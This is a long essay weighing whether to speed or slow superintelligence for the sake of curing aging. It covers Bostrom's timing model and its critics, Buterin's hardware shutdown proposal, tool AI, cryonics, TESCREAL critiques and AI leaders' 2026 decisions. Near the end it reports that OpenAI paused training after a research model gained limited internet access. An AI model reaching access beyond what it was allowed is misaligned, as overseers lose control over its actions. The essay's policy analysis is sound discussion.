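That is good evidence that an 81st year is worth having, but little evidence about a 500th, and most of Bostrom's 1,400 years fall far beyond a normal lifespan. Still, if people valued only the first hundred extra years, the break-even risk without discounting would be 71%. The limit on how many extra years people value would therefore have to be quite low to change his conclusion about whether to launch now or never.

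### The people the models leave out

Much of the criticism concerns future generations. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, says in *Full speed ahead!* that he cares about people who will live after him, and that such concern has no place in Bostrom's analysis. One reader on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper went further, likening the person-affecting view to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it. The comparison is unfair, because every living person counts equally under the view and some people hold it out of altruism. But it does bring out how strange the view's implications for extinction are. If everyone alive could have a long and happy life on condition that no one was ever born again, the view implies that there would be nothing to regret.

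Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He said that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, so the person-affecting view is closer than its rival to how they behave. He had argued in a 2003 paper that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction.

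If the truth is a mixture, it matters how much weight future people need before the answer changes. Another reader suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the selfish optimum is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19%. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy extends the wait to about 20 years and cuts the risk to 6%. On these inputs, a modest concern for future people removes about two thirds of the risk at launch.

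Other critics say that Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He measures their interests in years of good life, but many also want the world to go on, or to live in a world they can understand. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. His guess fits the reluctance most people would feel about the coin flip.

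Bostrom's paper considers one such wish, that one's children should live. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom answers that the young also love their parents and grandparents and might want to hurry for them, so the two effects roughly cancel out. That is reasonable if the young and old care about each other equally. Many parents would say they don't, and that a child's death is far worse than a grandparent's. The answer also covers only children who have already been born.

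### Consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent, which every hospital requires. A reader commenting on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's patient has no say and that a utilitarian planner picks the date. Häggström is shocked that the paper never mentions consent. He proposes that developers should have the informed consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before they launch a superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

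This objection holds even if all of Bostrom's numbers are right. An operation that raises a patient's life expectancy is still an assault if the patient has refused it. And because the old and the young have different interests, no single date could suit everyone. Growiec and Prettner observe that in reality a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

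Another reader looked at a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. His simple model then doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second a monstrous crime, but it is arguably less bad than the first, since humanity would survive it. Notes on Jones's 2023 talk to Markus Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describe a planner who likewise treats the death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of everyone's death.

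Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may also be different from allowing technology to advance. The first point is fair, but it is a large concession. If a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, the break-even figure is at most one consideration among several, and anyone arguing for speed needs a further reason to think that the others don't outweigh it.

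Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models. Several readers pointed out that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery, and that the medicine needed to extend life for centuries could extend suffering too. If failure meant 1,400 years of suffering, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Other readers complained that the main models compare superintelligence only with death at the usual age, even though ordinary medicine or narrower AI might also lengthen lives.

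Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer gets the benefit of a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he worries especially that it will encourage Dario Amodei. Jack Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the line below, he added that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky.

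## The case for longer lives and slower AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky hopes that people will one day stop dying of old age. He thinks a superintelligence could achieve this far faster than human scientists, but he wants to stop anyone from building one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written for the website of their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares say that they dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to creating such minds before anyone knows how to control them.

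Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who gives to both aging research and work on AI risk, comes to a milder conclusion. In a 2021 podcast he called aging the "final boss", according to TokenPost. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he wrote that delaying technology by even a decade has "incredibly high" costs, citing a century of rising life expectancy. He added that ending aging sounds utopian, but that putting a computer chip in nearly everything would also have sounded utopian in 1945. He makes an exception for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from other technologies and deserving of unique care.

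Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark lead the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Buterin has helped fund. Both argue that specialized AI can deliver most of the medical benefits without the danger, though neither is known mainly for wanting to live longer.

### What waiting would save and cost

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people would die because of a delay in building superintelligence. But they argue that a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone, so it "kills exactly the same people" it might have cured.

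How much this matters depends on how likely the catastrophe is. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. For someone who believes that, a delay of any length is worthwhile. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable estimate but has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%. If the risk is 10%, a dying person might well prefer to take it rather than wait.

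Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the choice between superintelligence now and superintelligence never. People who wait can still have it later, and if it brings centuries of life, a few years' delay is small compared with what they stand to gain. Aguirre makes the same point in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He writes that if humanity waits until the technology is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

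That is roughly true of a short delay. Most people now alive would survive a ten-year wait, but at the current death rate about 620 million would die, or one for every thirteen people now alive. Each of them would lose as many centuries of life as any survivor gained, so only the survivors would lose little by waiting.

Buterin takes the harm from delay more seriously and wants to accelerate some technologies while holding back others. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He would speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Some of these could also help against aging. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) mentions signs that viruses lingering in the body may contribute to Alzheimer's disease. If they do, he suggests, clearing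 them from every tissue might be "key to solving aging". Going from one disease to the whole of aging is a big step, and even the evidence on Alzheimer's is tentative.

He would start by making users, and perhaps developers, legally liable for the damage AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a chip into industrial AI hardware that would shut the hardware down unless three international bodies all signed a new authorization every week. A two-year pause would result in at most about 124 million additional deaths, even if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately.

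The same signatures would authorize every machine or none, so no government could exempt its army. But withholding them would shut down a hospital's drug-discovery cluster along with OpenAI's data centers. Consumer computers would keep running, and some biology models fit on those, but medical AI would slow down too. Buterin considers the scheme a stopgap because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

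Buterin is also uneasy about letting the more careful companies race ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticizes a plan favored by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded labs build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can and use the lead to make it safer. The plan resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Buterin objects that in practice the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both assume that the right people will get there first.

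### Tools instead of a general AI

If cures don't require superintelligence, people can slow AI development and still have longer lives. Tegmark told a Lisbon technology conference in 2024 that tool AI could cure diseases and that smarter-than-human general AI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He compared AI with biotechnology, where countries ban human cloning and still get vaccines.

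Aguirre and Tegmark define a tool by three properties: how capable a system is, how general it is, and how far it acts on its own. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable, but only at that game. Aguirre worries least about systems with one of these properties and considers systems with two to be useful but riskier. He would forbid AI that combines all three at or above human level. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports that Tegmark, speaking in 2025, wanted to prohibit superintelligence until the public accepted it and scientists could show that it was controllable.

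Their favorite medical example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment could take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, often within minutes. It does not choose which protein to study, order laboratory supplies or plan further work. Protein-design models work in the other direction. A biologist specifies a target, such as one on a cancer cell, and the model proposes new proteins that should stick to it. Somebody still has to make the proteins and test whether they stick.

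So narrow models can be far better than people at a hard problem in biology without any general agency. But protein folding suited a narrow model unusually well. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public database, which gave AlphaFold well over 100,000 examples with known answers. The equivalent for aging would be records of a vast number of people who had received different treatments and whom researchers had followed until they died. Nobody has such a dataset or could assemble one quickly.

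Fortune (2026) quotes Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, as saying that protein structure accounts for perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. Ricks still wants more narrow models because biology, unlike human language, doesn't follow the same rules everywhere. He therefore supports Aguirre's method but gives no reason to hope it will be quick, since researchers would have to define each of the other problems and collect data for it.

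### Which parts of aging research need more

Cellular reprogramming is a fair test of what narrow models can do. A narrow model could propose improved versions of the Yamanaka factors, and OpenAI built Retro a model to do that. Biological-age clocks, which estimate how aged a person is from molecules in the body, are also narrow models. Another model might learn to tell from a microscope image whether a cell is starting to lose its identity.

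It is harder to see a narrow model working out what to do about the mice whose livers failed after four days of reprogramming. Someone has to connect that result with other experiments in which the kidneys or the skin did better, suggest an explanation, and choose the next experiment. The explanation may involve metabolism, the immune system and the chemistry of the drug that switches the genes on. This takes broad reasoning, which people already do. Aguirre argues that medicine already has biologists and should give them better tools. He would rather use AI to bring out the genius of millions of people than fill a server farm with "a million digital geniuses".

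Amodei is counting on those digital geniuses for his "compressed 21st century". They would do the biologist's whole job, including deciding what to try next, so they would combine the three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. A laboratory robot that makes thousands of variants of one protein, tests them and picks the next batch is less troubling because, although it is capable and fairly autonomous, it cannot do anything else. Much of the repetitive work in aging research could probably be automated this way without breaking Aguirre's rule.

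Tegmark's plan for safe tools relies on powerful AI more than his slogan suggests. People would specify exactly what a tool should do, and a strong but untrusted AI would write the program and a mathematical proof that the program met the specification. A simple checker could verify the proof even if nobody understood the program. This is a promising way to make reliable software, but it is less useful for medicine, because no one can describe the human body completely enough to prove that a drug won't cause cancer ten years later.

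### Too slow for people alive now?

Aguirre admits that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost". He doesn't estimate how much longer. If general AI would bring an effective treatment for aging in 10 years and scientists with narrow tools would need 30, most 75-year-olds in rich countries would live long enough to get it from general AI, but hardly any would live the full 30 years. At today's death rate, the extra 20 years would mean more than 1.2 billion deaths, or about 15% of the number of people now alive. If the treatment gave centuries of life, the fast route would be better for the average living person as long as it added less than roughly 15 percentage points to the risk of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is far above that, but someone who puts it at 5% and cares only about people now alive should prefer general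 AI.

Those who favor general AI also doubt that medical progress can be separated from progress in everything else. An MRI scanner needs liquid helium, and hospitals can get it only because an industry extracts and cools it. AI that could do many different jobs would improve the factories, instruments and software that medicine depends on. On this view, such AI is both useful and dangerous because it can replace human workers, so a version without the danger would also lose much of the benefit.

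Recent experience gives this reply some support. Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. One of Anthropic's internal models sped up molecular biology software, which a protein-folding model can't do. Even OpenAI's narrow tool for Retro started as a small version of GPT-4o, a general model, so a ban on general AI years ago would have kept OpenAI from building it that way. Aguirre could answer that he doesn't object to GPT-4o. He wrote in early 2025 that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Developers have since gone well past that level, so his proposal now requires them to give up some existing capability as well as stop adding more.

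Mathematics may be a poor guide to medicine, though, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a biologist has to wait for results from experiments on mice. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that poor data, bad incentives and the complexity of biology hold back cancer cures more than any lack of intelligence. If she is right, delaying superintelligence would cause fewer deaths than supporters of superintelligence fear. But narrow AI would also achieve less than Aguirre hopes, because it too works by adding intelligence.

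Some people who want longer lives would also move money from AI to longevity research. AI companies spend so much more than the longevity sector that even a small part of their budgets would transform it. But investors fund AI because they expect it to earn money in every industry, and a ban on superintelligence would give them no reason to spend the same sums on aging.

### Cryonics as a way to wait

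Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that people who can't wait have their brains preserved. Long-term memories seem to lie mainly in the pattern of connections between brain cells, and that pattern survives when the cells stop firing, for example under deep anesthesia. Preservation uses chemicals, extreme cold or both to fix the pattern in place soon after death. If a later civilization can repair the brain or copy its contents, the person can resume their life some decades later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore someone from a properly preserved brain.

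Nobody has ever revived a preserved person, and no one knows whether preservation keeps everything that matters. In surveys by researchers who favor preservation, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40% that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically put the chance of ever reviving such a patient at 25%.

With a 25% chance of working, preservation is a weak substitute for a cure. A dying person choosing between an immediate launch of superintelligence and preservation followed by a perfectly safe launch later would have better odds with the immediate launch unless its risk of catastrophe was above 75%. They might still choose preservation to avoid endangering everyone else. Preservation also does little for people with advanced Alzheimer's, who have lost many of their neural connections before they die.

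When readers of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence raised cryonics, he replied that there was a decent chance existing methods already worked, but that hardly anyone used them. He agreed that progress in cryonics would be a reason to launch superintelligence later.

### Does wanting a longer life make people want faster AI?

Alex P, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and has spent time in longevity circles, found it "exceedingly common" there for people to expect AI to cure aging and to dismiss worries about safety. This is one participant's impression, but it fits the timing argument. Alex P adds that real progress against aging would make these people less opposed to slowing AI.

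The individual cases don't follow a pattern. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to start the longevity project Rejuve, wants long lives as much as Yudkowsky does, but the two disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) calls Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" and attacks Amodei's September 2026 call for the frontier labs to slow down. Amodei has himself forecast lifespans of 150 years, and Goertzel reports that Altman, Retro's first funder, quickly co-signed the call.

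## Critics who see ideology or self-interest

Some critics see the dispute between people who want fast AI to extend lives and people who would rather wait as a quarrel within one movement, and they object to the movement itself. Others think AI companies talk about cures and immortality mainly to sell AI. The two criticisms often appear in the same book, although only the first assumes that AI leaders believe what they say about death.

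### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought. The first two are transhumanism and extropianism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to transform the world, and cosmists want people to merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists give priority to the far future. Torres mentions being an active member of these circles from 2009 to 2019 in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026).

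Gebru and Torres set out their case in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, which starts from an engineering problem. Engineers can test a system that has a specific job. Artificial general intelligence has no specific job, so nobody can say which tests it would have to pass. Why, then, do so many companies treat building it as an obvious goal? (The Center for Genetics and Society reprinted the abstract, which puts the problem this way.)

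Gebru and Torres argue that the goal comes from eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the history they give in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres put the TESCREAL movements in that wave. One link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also find a shared preoccupation with IQ, a shared expectation of either paradise or apocalypse, and many of the same rich backers. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, adds that AI builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability for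 the harm their systems do now.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres treats interest in longevity as evidence of transhumanism. Torres cites Sam Altman's deposit with Nectome, the brain-preservation company, and writes that he "secretly donated" $180 million to Retro Biosciences. Altman did keep the payment quiet for about a year, but it was an investment. A donation would be much better evidence of what he believes.

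Torres has a stronger case about Dario Amodei. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) argues that his promise to cure diseases is marketing and that the real aim is to replace humanity with something "posthuman". The evidence is a passage on "biological freedom", or control over one's own body, in Amodei's 2024 essay. The extropians called much the same idea "morphological freedom". As Torres's theory would predict, Amodei's public forecasts narrowed from a lifespan of 150 years to a list of diseases as his audience grew. But he published the passage himself, so he has hardly hidden it, and it describes individuals choosing for themselves. The aim of replacing humanity is Torres's inference. Amodei may have dropped the longer lifespan because cures for diseases are easier to defend.

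*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes a New York Times interview in which Peter Thiel hesitated for some time before saying that the human race should survive. He then said he wanted people to be able to transform themselves completely, in heart, mind and body. Torres told Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Whether or not they do, that is different from wanting to stay alive. Retro and NewLimit are trying to make old cells work like young ones, which would be pointless for anyone who expected to give up their biological body soon.

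### Does the label explain anything?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is informative. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. That definition covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres sees no contradiction, because both men want the same high-tech future and disagree only about whether AI will kill everyone before it arrives. That also fairly describes the difference between Yudkowsky and Goertzel. But if the label fits supporters of both a ban and a race, it can't explain why someone races to build AI.

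The appeal to ancestry is even weaker as an argument about what is true, because Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a drug slows aging in people. Statisticians who analyze trials of aging drugs routinely use correlation and regression, both of which Galton developed.

Gebru and Torres also say that the old prejudices are still widespread in the movement. Torres's best-known example is an email that Nick Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list, in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologized for using a racial slur in the email, though Torres says he did not retract the claim about intelligence. Bostrom has also listed, among the risks to humanity's future, the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children. These charges are serious and could reasonably affect whether someone trusts Bostrom's judgment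 about whose lives matter. But they don't show how common such views are among the thousands of people the label covers, which would take something like a survey.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which maps the disputes between camps of AI researchers, reports that some critics think TESCREAL ideas undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment. The critique is strongest on moral legitimacy, because being right that aging is treatable does not by itself entitle a group to decide how much risk everyone else should run to treat it.

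Treating aging also has little in common with what made eugenics notorious, because a drug for 70-year-olds doesn't determine who is born. Embryo screening, which Amodei also forecasts, is more similar.

The two sides disagree less about what to build than their language suggests. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommends nearly the same thing, which he calls tools, although Torres treats the institute as the moderate wing of TESCREAL. A model that only redesigns proteins ought to satisfy all three.

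### Becker's sales pitch

In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker (2025), a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks a vision of the future and the people who sell it. In that future, trillions of people live in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. His publisher's description says that such obsessions "are about oligarchic power". Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* summarizes his verdict as implausible and morally fraught. He also diagnoses "engineer's disease", the belief that engineering can solve anything. A review reposted in Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* says he calls the whole vision a sales pitch driven by the fear of death, and portrays Ray Kurzweil as a man trying to resurrect his father as a chatbot.

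The important charge is implausibility, which has to be resolved with biological evidence. Kurzweil's grief may explain why he cares so much, but it doesn't affect whether a simulated patient can stand in for a real one. Fear of death also motivates much of ordinary medicine. Many people have founded cancer charities after losing a parent, and this is not usually considered a reason to doubt the research.

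The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar criticism but focuses more on commercial motives. It says that OpenAI and others took up the term "AGI" in the 2010s and that it became "central to their marketing efforts". That is easy to believe, and it gives investors a reason to discount the companies' promises. But a company can believe in what it advertises, so the marketing doesn't show that the belief is insincere.

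### A substitute for religion

Torres describes transhumanism as a religion that atheists invented in the 20th century because they missed the old one. It promises eternal life and offers cryonics as a kind of resurrection for those who die too early. It replaces God with a benevolent superintelligence and the devil with a hostile one. Some believers have also compared it to religion. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, Ben Goertzel hopes for a future science that permits "achieving, by scientific means, most of the promises of religions".

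The comparison to religion is partly right, because prophets of the end of the world tend to move the date when it passes, and forecasts of longevity escape velocity and superintelligence have slipped too. But forecasts about aging can fail in a laboratory, as the one about rejuvenated mice did, while no experiment could refute the promise of heaven. Some believers in life extension also already have a religion. Thiel is a Christian, and Mormons in Utah founded a transhumanist association in 2006.

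In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, which warns that putting a human creation in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can appear to speak. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he warned of wider inequality, weaker democracy and damage to "what it means to be human". He did not treat AI developers as a rival church. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped him present the document, according to Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*.

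Neither warning is mainly about living longer, but Pope Benedict XVI addressed that directly in his Easter sermon of 2010. He thought that if medicine let people live for several hundred years, humanity would grow extraordinarily old, leave no room for the young, and lose its ability to innovate. The argument doesn't require religious belief, and Elon Musk also made it when he said that long lives would suffocate society. It justifies concern about retirement ages, inheritance and terms of office, but it seems a poor reason to let a healthy woman of 90 die, since societies have other ways to make room for the young.

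### Who would get the treatments

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues that the utopia promised as liberation for all of humanity rests on an idea of "Man" that leaves out Black and marginalized people. Existing gaps in lifespan give some grounds for that suspicion. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, and no drug for aging contributed to that gap.

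The usual reply is that new medicines start expensive and become cheap, and HIV treatment is the best example. In 2000 a year of combination therapy cost more than $10,000. Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered it for $350 in 2001, and it now costs poor countries less than $50. But the price fell because activists, generic drug makers and donors forced it down, and millions of people died before that happened. The price of insulin rose instead, and a century after its discovery some American patients were paying hundreds of dollars a vial.

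Whether most people could afford a treatment for aging depends largely on what form it takes. The diabetes drug metformin costs pennies a pill. Partial reprogramming is currently done with gene therapy, and Luxturna, a gene therapy for a rare form of blindness, went on sale in the United States at $425,000 an eye. A reprogramming therapy that needed a separate version for each organ could be too expensive for most people for decades, even in rich countries. Governments would have a strong reason to pay for the therapy if it kept people out of nursing homes, but a weaker one if it mainly lengthened retirement.

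A temporary gap in access would also do more harm than it does with goods such as phones, because many people would die during a ten-year wait for a treatment for aging. If only the rich lived to 150, they could go on accumulating money and power for another lifetime.

Critics also object that the money could have been spent on other things. Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths* calls posthuman utopias distractions from the present. There are already cheaper ways to lengthen lives. About 1.4 billion people have high blood pressure, and only around one in five has it under control, although the pills are old and cheap. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that malaria programs can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, Altman's $180 million would have saved some 36,000 people, mostly small children, and given them a total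 of roughly two million years of life.

This comparison is powerful but not conclusive. If Retro added ten healthy years to every life, people now alive would gain about 80 billion years. Even if only a tenth of them got the treatment, a 1 in 4,000 chance that Altman's money made the difference would match the expected gain from the malaria programs. It is unclear whether the chance is that high, especially since several richer companies are pursuing similar therapies.

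It also isn't clear that longevity research takes money from the poor. People who invested in NewLimit for a return probably wouldn't have donated that money to global health instead. The damage to global health has come from cuts to health aid, which fell from about $50 billion in 2024 to $39 billion in 2025, mostly because the United States reduced its share. Musk, who was then running the government's cost-cutting office, boasted of feeding the American aid agency "into the wood chipper". His part in those cuts is better evidence that an AI leader has harmed the health of poor people than anyone's stake in a longevity company.

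### Does fear of death make AI leaders reckless?

Becker's remark about the fear of death suggests a more specific accusation, that AI leaders accept a risk to everyone because they want superintelligence to arrive in time to save their own lives. If the accusation is true, one would expect the leaders who most want to live longer to be the most willing to take that risk, the oldest to be in the greatest hurry, and all of them to resist slowing down even if their rivals also slowed down.

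Several AI leaders have said things that fit this criticism. A third of the money Altman put into his two largest investments went to Retro, and he assumed that his brain would be uploaded one day. Larry Ellison, now 82, told a biographer in the 1990s that death had never made any sense to him. Amodei's father died of an illness in 2006, a few years before a new treatment made it far more survivable. Amodei brought this up in a 2025 interview to explain why he resents being called a doomer. His motive there is grief for someone else, though, and he would have it even if he expected to die tomorrow.

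But one problem with the accusation is that a middle-aged man who is terrified of dying should be among the most cautious people in the industry. An average American man of Altman's age, 41, has about a 0.3% chance of dying in the next year. If he cares only about surviving to enjoy a cure, and thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, Bostrom's argument implies that he should wait another year if safety research would cut that risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A reduction to 18% would be about eight times that large. Ellison has more to gain from haste, but he builds data centers and does not decide when OpenAI trains a model.

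The calculation changes if rivals will go ahead anyway, because one company would remove little of the risk by waiting. In that case, however, competition explains the haste, and a leader with no interest in living longer would feel the same pressure.

The individual cases don't fit the accusation either, though there are too few to prove much. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at 10 to 20% and Amodei's at 10 to 25%, yet both men run frontier labs. Musk said in 2022 that he wasn't afraid of dying and that death would come as a relief. Yudkowsky, who hates death as much as anyone in the field, wants AI development to stop.

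### What they did in 2026

In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly. Amodei called on the labs to slow down, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he ruled out a 2026 stock market listing on safety grounds and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable.

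Altman also said he didn't know how anyone could estimate that risk, so the statement doesn't commit him to stopping at any particular point. Three weeks later he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*. The two positions are consistent, since accepting some harm, as almost every technology requires, is far short of accepting extinction.

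OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

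This conduct is only weak evidence against the idea that AI leaders are rushing to save their own lives. An average man in his early forties has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying in any six weeks, so even someone selfishly seeking immortality would risk little by waiting that long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Postponing a stock market listing does not necessarily slow AI at all. The leaders' support for a joint slowdown is better evidence, because a man racing against his own death would have little reason to want his rivals to slow down too. It will be stronger evidence if they keep to it for a year or more.

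Other explanations fit the same events. OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure, which any competent engineer would stop to fix. Public pressure could explain the timing of Altman's interview, which he gave in the week of Coxon's warning, but it explains Anthropic's delay less well, since that came almost three months later. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thinks the safety fears are valid but wonders whether the apocalypse is easier to talk about than present concerns. She also points out that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. They would like to sell some of their shares, so postponing the IPO works against their interests. The postponement may also have spared OpenAI from selling shares during a panic, although Anthropic managed to do so two months later. A joint slowdown can also benefit companies that are already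 ahead.

In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) goes further and argues that AI leaders' warnings of extinction conceal reactionary political aims. If both promises of cures and warnings of disaster are propaganda, nothing an AI leader says could count in his favor. Her theory may be right about some of them, but it needs evidence of what they do in private.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a little evidence of that kind by making public some of the founders' private emails. In one, sent to Musk in May 2015, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email doesn't mention aging or death, but people have little reason to tell a business partner that they are afraid of dying. Altman was also trying to interest a rich man who already distrusted Google, so even this private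 email isn't reliable evidence of his motives.

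## Can AI speed up aging research? The OpenAI and Retro experiment

Biologists can test whether AI helps aging research by making the molecules a model proposes and trying them on cells. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences ran the best-known test of this kind. They used a language model to redesign two of the four Yamanaka factors, the proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the new versions raised the usual signs of reprogramming in human cells to more than 50 times the level the natural ones produced.

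Retro, which Altman had funded, approached OpenAI about a year before the project became public in January 2025, according to the MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Created an AI Model For Longevity Science*. By that January, the companies already had the 50-fold figure.

### A language model for proteins

Proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write any protein as a string of letters. A language model can learn to continue these strings much as it learns to continue sentences. Evolution has discarded most sequences that don't work, so a model that learns to predict the surviving ones well also learns some of what keeps a protein working.

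OpenAI made GPT-4b micro from a small version of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it on protein sequences, along with some biological text and some 3D structures converted into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. For many of the proteins, the researchers added context, such as a written description, related sequences that had evolved alongside the protein, and other proteins known to interact with it. A scientist could then put the same kinds of context into a prompt to steer the model towards a protein with particular properties. The designs kept improving as prompts grew to 64,000 tokens, a length OpenAI calls unprecedented for a protein sequence model. Retro's scientists used something close to "few-shot" prompting, in which the user gives the model several worked examples and then a new case to complete.

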